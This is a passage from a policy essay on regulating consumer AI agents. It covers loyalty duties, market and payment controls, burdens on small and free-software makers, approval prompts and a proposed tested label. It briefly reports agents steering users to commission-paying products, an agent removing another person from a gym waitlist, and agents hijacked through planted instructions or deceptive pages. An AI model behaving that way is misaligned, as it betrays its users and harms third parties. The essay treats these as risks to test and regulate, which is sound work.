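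The law already has such duties for human agents, and *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses them to analyze software. In one example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million by trading on a retail website. The instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should check back, or whether it may delegate work. Agency law fills such gaps with general duties of care and loyalty, and Warner's reference to a user's "reasonable expectations" does much the same.

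Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping agents honest will be enough. An employer can offer a human agent a bonus, monitor the work or go to court, but software makes decisions that are hard to interpret, at a speed and scale that no person can follow. This is a good reason to place the duty on the seller, who does respond to fines, and to test for disloyalty instead of waiting for customers to notice it. A tester could give an agent several hundred shopping tasks in which the best product pays the seller no commission and a slightly worse one does. If the agent picks the worse product more often than it does when neither product pays a commission, the seller should have to explain the difference.

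A strict duty of loyalty has drawbacks. Davis Wright Tremaine expects the bill's duties to put pressure on businesses that depend on advertising and user profiles, and to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees. Some people would accept a few sponsored suggestions in return for a free agent, and a duty that nobody can waive might deny them that choice. But the draft forbids gains that come at the user's expense, not commissions as such, so a seller could still earn a commission on a product that was the best match anyway. People also respond to honest information about an agent's objective, as buyers did in Erlei's experiment, so disclosure may be enough for cheap purchases, with a firm duty for insurance, credit and medical decisions.

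An agent's loyalty to its user does not help other people and may even hurt them. The agent that removed another gym member from a waitlist was, if anything, too loyal to its user.

### What markets may supply on their own

The best argument against new rules is that companies have their own reasons to provide control. Concern for reputation has already had some effect. Perplexity added approval prompts to Comet after security researchers embarrassed the company, and Anthropic paid for tests comparing its agent with OpenAI's and published the result. But both cases depended on specialists. Few ordinary users ever experience a serious failure, so their reviews will mostly be about speed and convenience.

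App stores could do more, because a phone's operating system can enforce a permission regardless of how the app is designed. Apple's tracking prompt is the best example of a private rule that worked. But Apple publishes privacy labels without checking them, and competition authorities have penalized it for how it ran the tracking prompt. App stores also can't control agents that run on a user's own computer, such as OpenClaw, or agents that people use through a website.

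Private control looks strongest in payments. A card issuer can refuse any charge above a limit, and it has an interest in preventing fraud. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) extends this idea to every organization that deals with agents. Loosemore, who advises such organizations, recommends that they limit the action itself with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer before anything unusual or irreversible, a receipt and a way to undo. These limits work even if the agent doesn't identify itself or an attacker has taken it over. Banks will probably adopt them readily, but a shop has less reason to ask for confirmation when the likely result is a lost sale.

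Existing card protection may also be weaker than shoppers expect. It covers unauthorized charges, and someone who gave an agent her card has arguably authorized whatever it buys. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the current rules on unauthorized transactions offer only a partial analogy. The firm's example is an agent that is asked to book "a good hotel" and books a far more expensive room than the customer had in mind.

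A warranty could separate good agents from bad ones without any test. Of the two agents described earlier, the careless seller's fails badly in one month out of 100 and the careful seller's in one month out of 500, at $300 per failure. Covering these losses would cost the careless seller $3 per customer per month and the careful seller 60 cents. The careless seller could make the same promise, but keeping it would cost $2.40 more. Warranties work well for wrong purchases, where both sides have records, but badly for deleted photographs, which have no price. Some customers would also blame the agent for purchases they regretted.

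Clear liability rules would help create a market for insurance against agents' mistakes. Companies insure themselves against claims they expect to pay, so while nobody knows who is liable for those mistakes, sellers have little reason to buy insurance and insurers have little reason to inspect agents.

Private control is therefore likely to be good where money moves and someone in the payment chain can lose it. Regulators can leave much of the work on payments to banks and card networks. No one protects inboxes, files or other people's time in a comparable way, and most of the worst incidents in the earlier cases involved one of these.

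### Small makers and free software

Testing has a fixed cost, which favors large companies. If a yearly test costs $50,000, a seller with a million customers pays 5 cents per customer, while one with 1,000 customers pays $50. Ferguson, who opposes new laws for now, warns against listening only to established companies about how they want the government to regulate them.

The June draft of Warner's bill could be particularly awkward for free software. Its definition of a provider includes people who run an agent only for their own use, so anyone running OpenClaw on their own computer would apparently have to register with the FTC for it to use the new access rights. Declaring compliance may be quick, but it's hard to see what the FTC would do with registrations from hundreds of thousands of hobbyists. But Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) argues that the bill helps start-ups compete on equal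 terms with the biggest companies, and guaranteed access to Amazon might well be worth more to a small seller than the cost of registering.

Exempting small makers completely would be a mistake, because an agent from a small maker can also send someone hundreds of unwanted messages. It would be better to make tests compulsory only above a threshold, say 100,000 customers, and to exempt personal use from registration. Everyone who distributes an agent to the public, even for free, could still have to ship it with safe defaults. For OpenClaw, this would mean turning on the sandbox and closing the control interface to the internet until the owner decides otherwise. Changing a default costs almost nothing, experienced users can change it back, and anyone can check it in public code.

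### Why the law shouldn't require approval of every action

Opponents of regulation are right to oppose a law that would require an approval prompt for each action. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so such a law would entrench a weak control and give sellers a reason to stop working on better ones.

None of the laws and proposals above makes prompts compulsory, but they could become so indirectly. CERRE recommends proportionate rules that treat an agent whose every step the consumer confirms differently from one that acts alone. If agents that ask get lighter treatment, the easiest way for a seller to escape the stricter rules is to add prompts. A seller could also use the clicks in court as proof that the customer agreed. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, UK regulators think human involvement in significant decisions must be real and not a rubber stamp.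 Legislators could apply this by counting a prompt in a seller's favor only if tests show that ordinary users catch mistakes with it. Judging by Yan's experiment, prompts that are rare, in plain language and about something the user understands might pass.

A more general worry is that any rule written now will soon be out of date. CERRE considers delay the greater danger, because the EU's earlier laws on online platforms arrived after a few companies had already become dominant. Ferguson would wait until existing law has proved inadequate. The timing can differ by rule. A requirement that agents stop when told to is unlikely to become outdated, whereas a list of approved defenses against prompt injection could be obsolete within months.

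### A label that a tester could check

A label for agents should report results and let the seller choose the method. The table shows an example label for the shopper's controllable agent, with invented figures.

| Line on the label | What the tester does | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Tries to make the agent exceed its cap, including through deceptive web pages | $50 a week, no breach in 300 attempts |
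| Time to stop | Sends stop commands from a phone and a computer in the middle of tasks | 4 seconds at the slowest |
| Unwanted actions | Has ordinary people run errands on default settings, with planted opportunities for overreach | 6 in 100 went through |
| Planted instructions | Attacks the agent, revising the text up to 64 times per task | 31 in 100 tasks hijacked |
| Log | Compares the log with the test accounts' own bank and mail records | 99 in 100 actions recorded |
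| Undo | Deletes, sends and buys things, then tries to reverse each | Files and mail for 30 days, payments not covered |
| Loyalty | Offers a worse product that pays the seller a commission | Chose it in 3 of 100 tasks |
| Who pays for mistakes | Claims refunds for purchases the user didn't approve | Seller refunded all of them within 10 days |

Eight lines are too many to read while signing up. The spending limit, the time to stop and who pays for mistakes could appear beside the price, because they are easy to understand and concern the buyer's own money. The other five could be one click away, for reviewers, competitors and companies that buy in bulk.

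If a test finds no breaches of an agent's cap, the label should give the number of attempts and avoid the word "safe". If an agent breaches its cap with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing no breach in n attempts is (1 − p) to the power n. For 300 attempts and a p of 1 percent, that is about 5 percent. So 300 attempts without a breach rule out, with about 95 percent confidence, only breach rates above about 1 in 100. Ruling out rates above 1 in 500 takes about 1,500 attempts.

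Sellers shouldn't choose their own testers. Warner's draft bars the FTC from recognizing a certifier that a single provider owns or that earns most of its revenue from one provider. A certifier with ten equal clients would pass this test, but each client could still threaten to switch to a more lenient rival. It would be better for a public body to assign laboratories at random and pay them from a common fee. The laboratories should sign up as ordinary customers so that they test the product people actually get. The public body should also occasionally submit to them an agent with known faults, much as US auditors once submitted a gasoline-powered alarm clock to Energy Star.

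The label would lapse six months after the test, because attackers improve even when the agent doesn't change. After a major change, such as a new underlying model, a laboratory would have 30 days to retest the agent before the label lapsed. If a spot check found a payment above the cap, the label would lapse at once. Existing subscribers should get a notice in the app whenever the label lapses, since their cards are on file.
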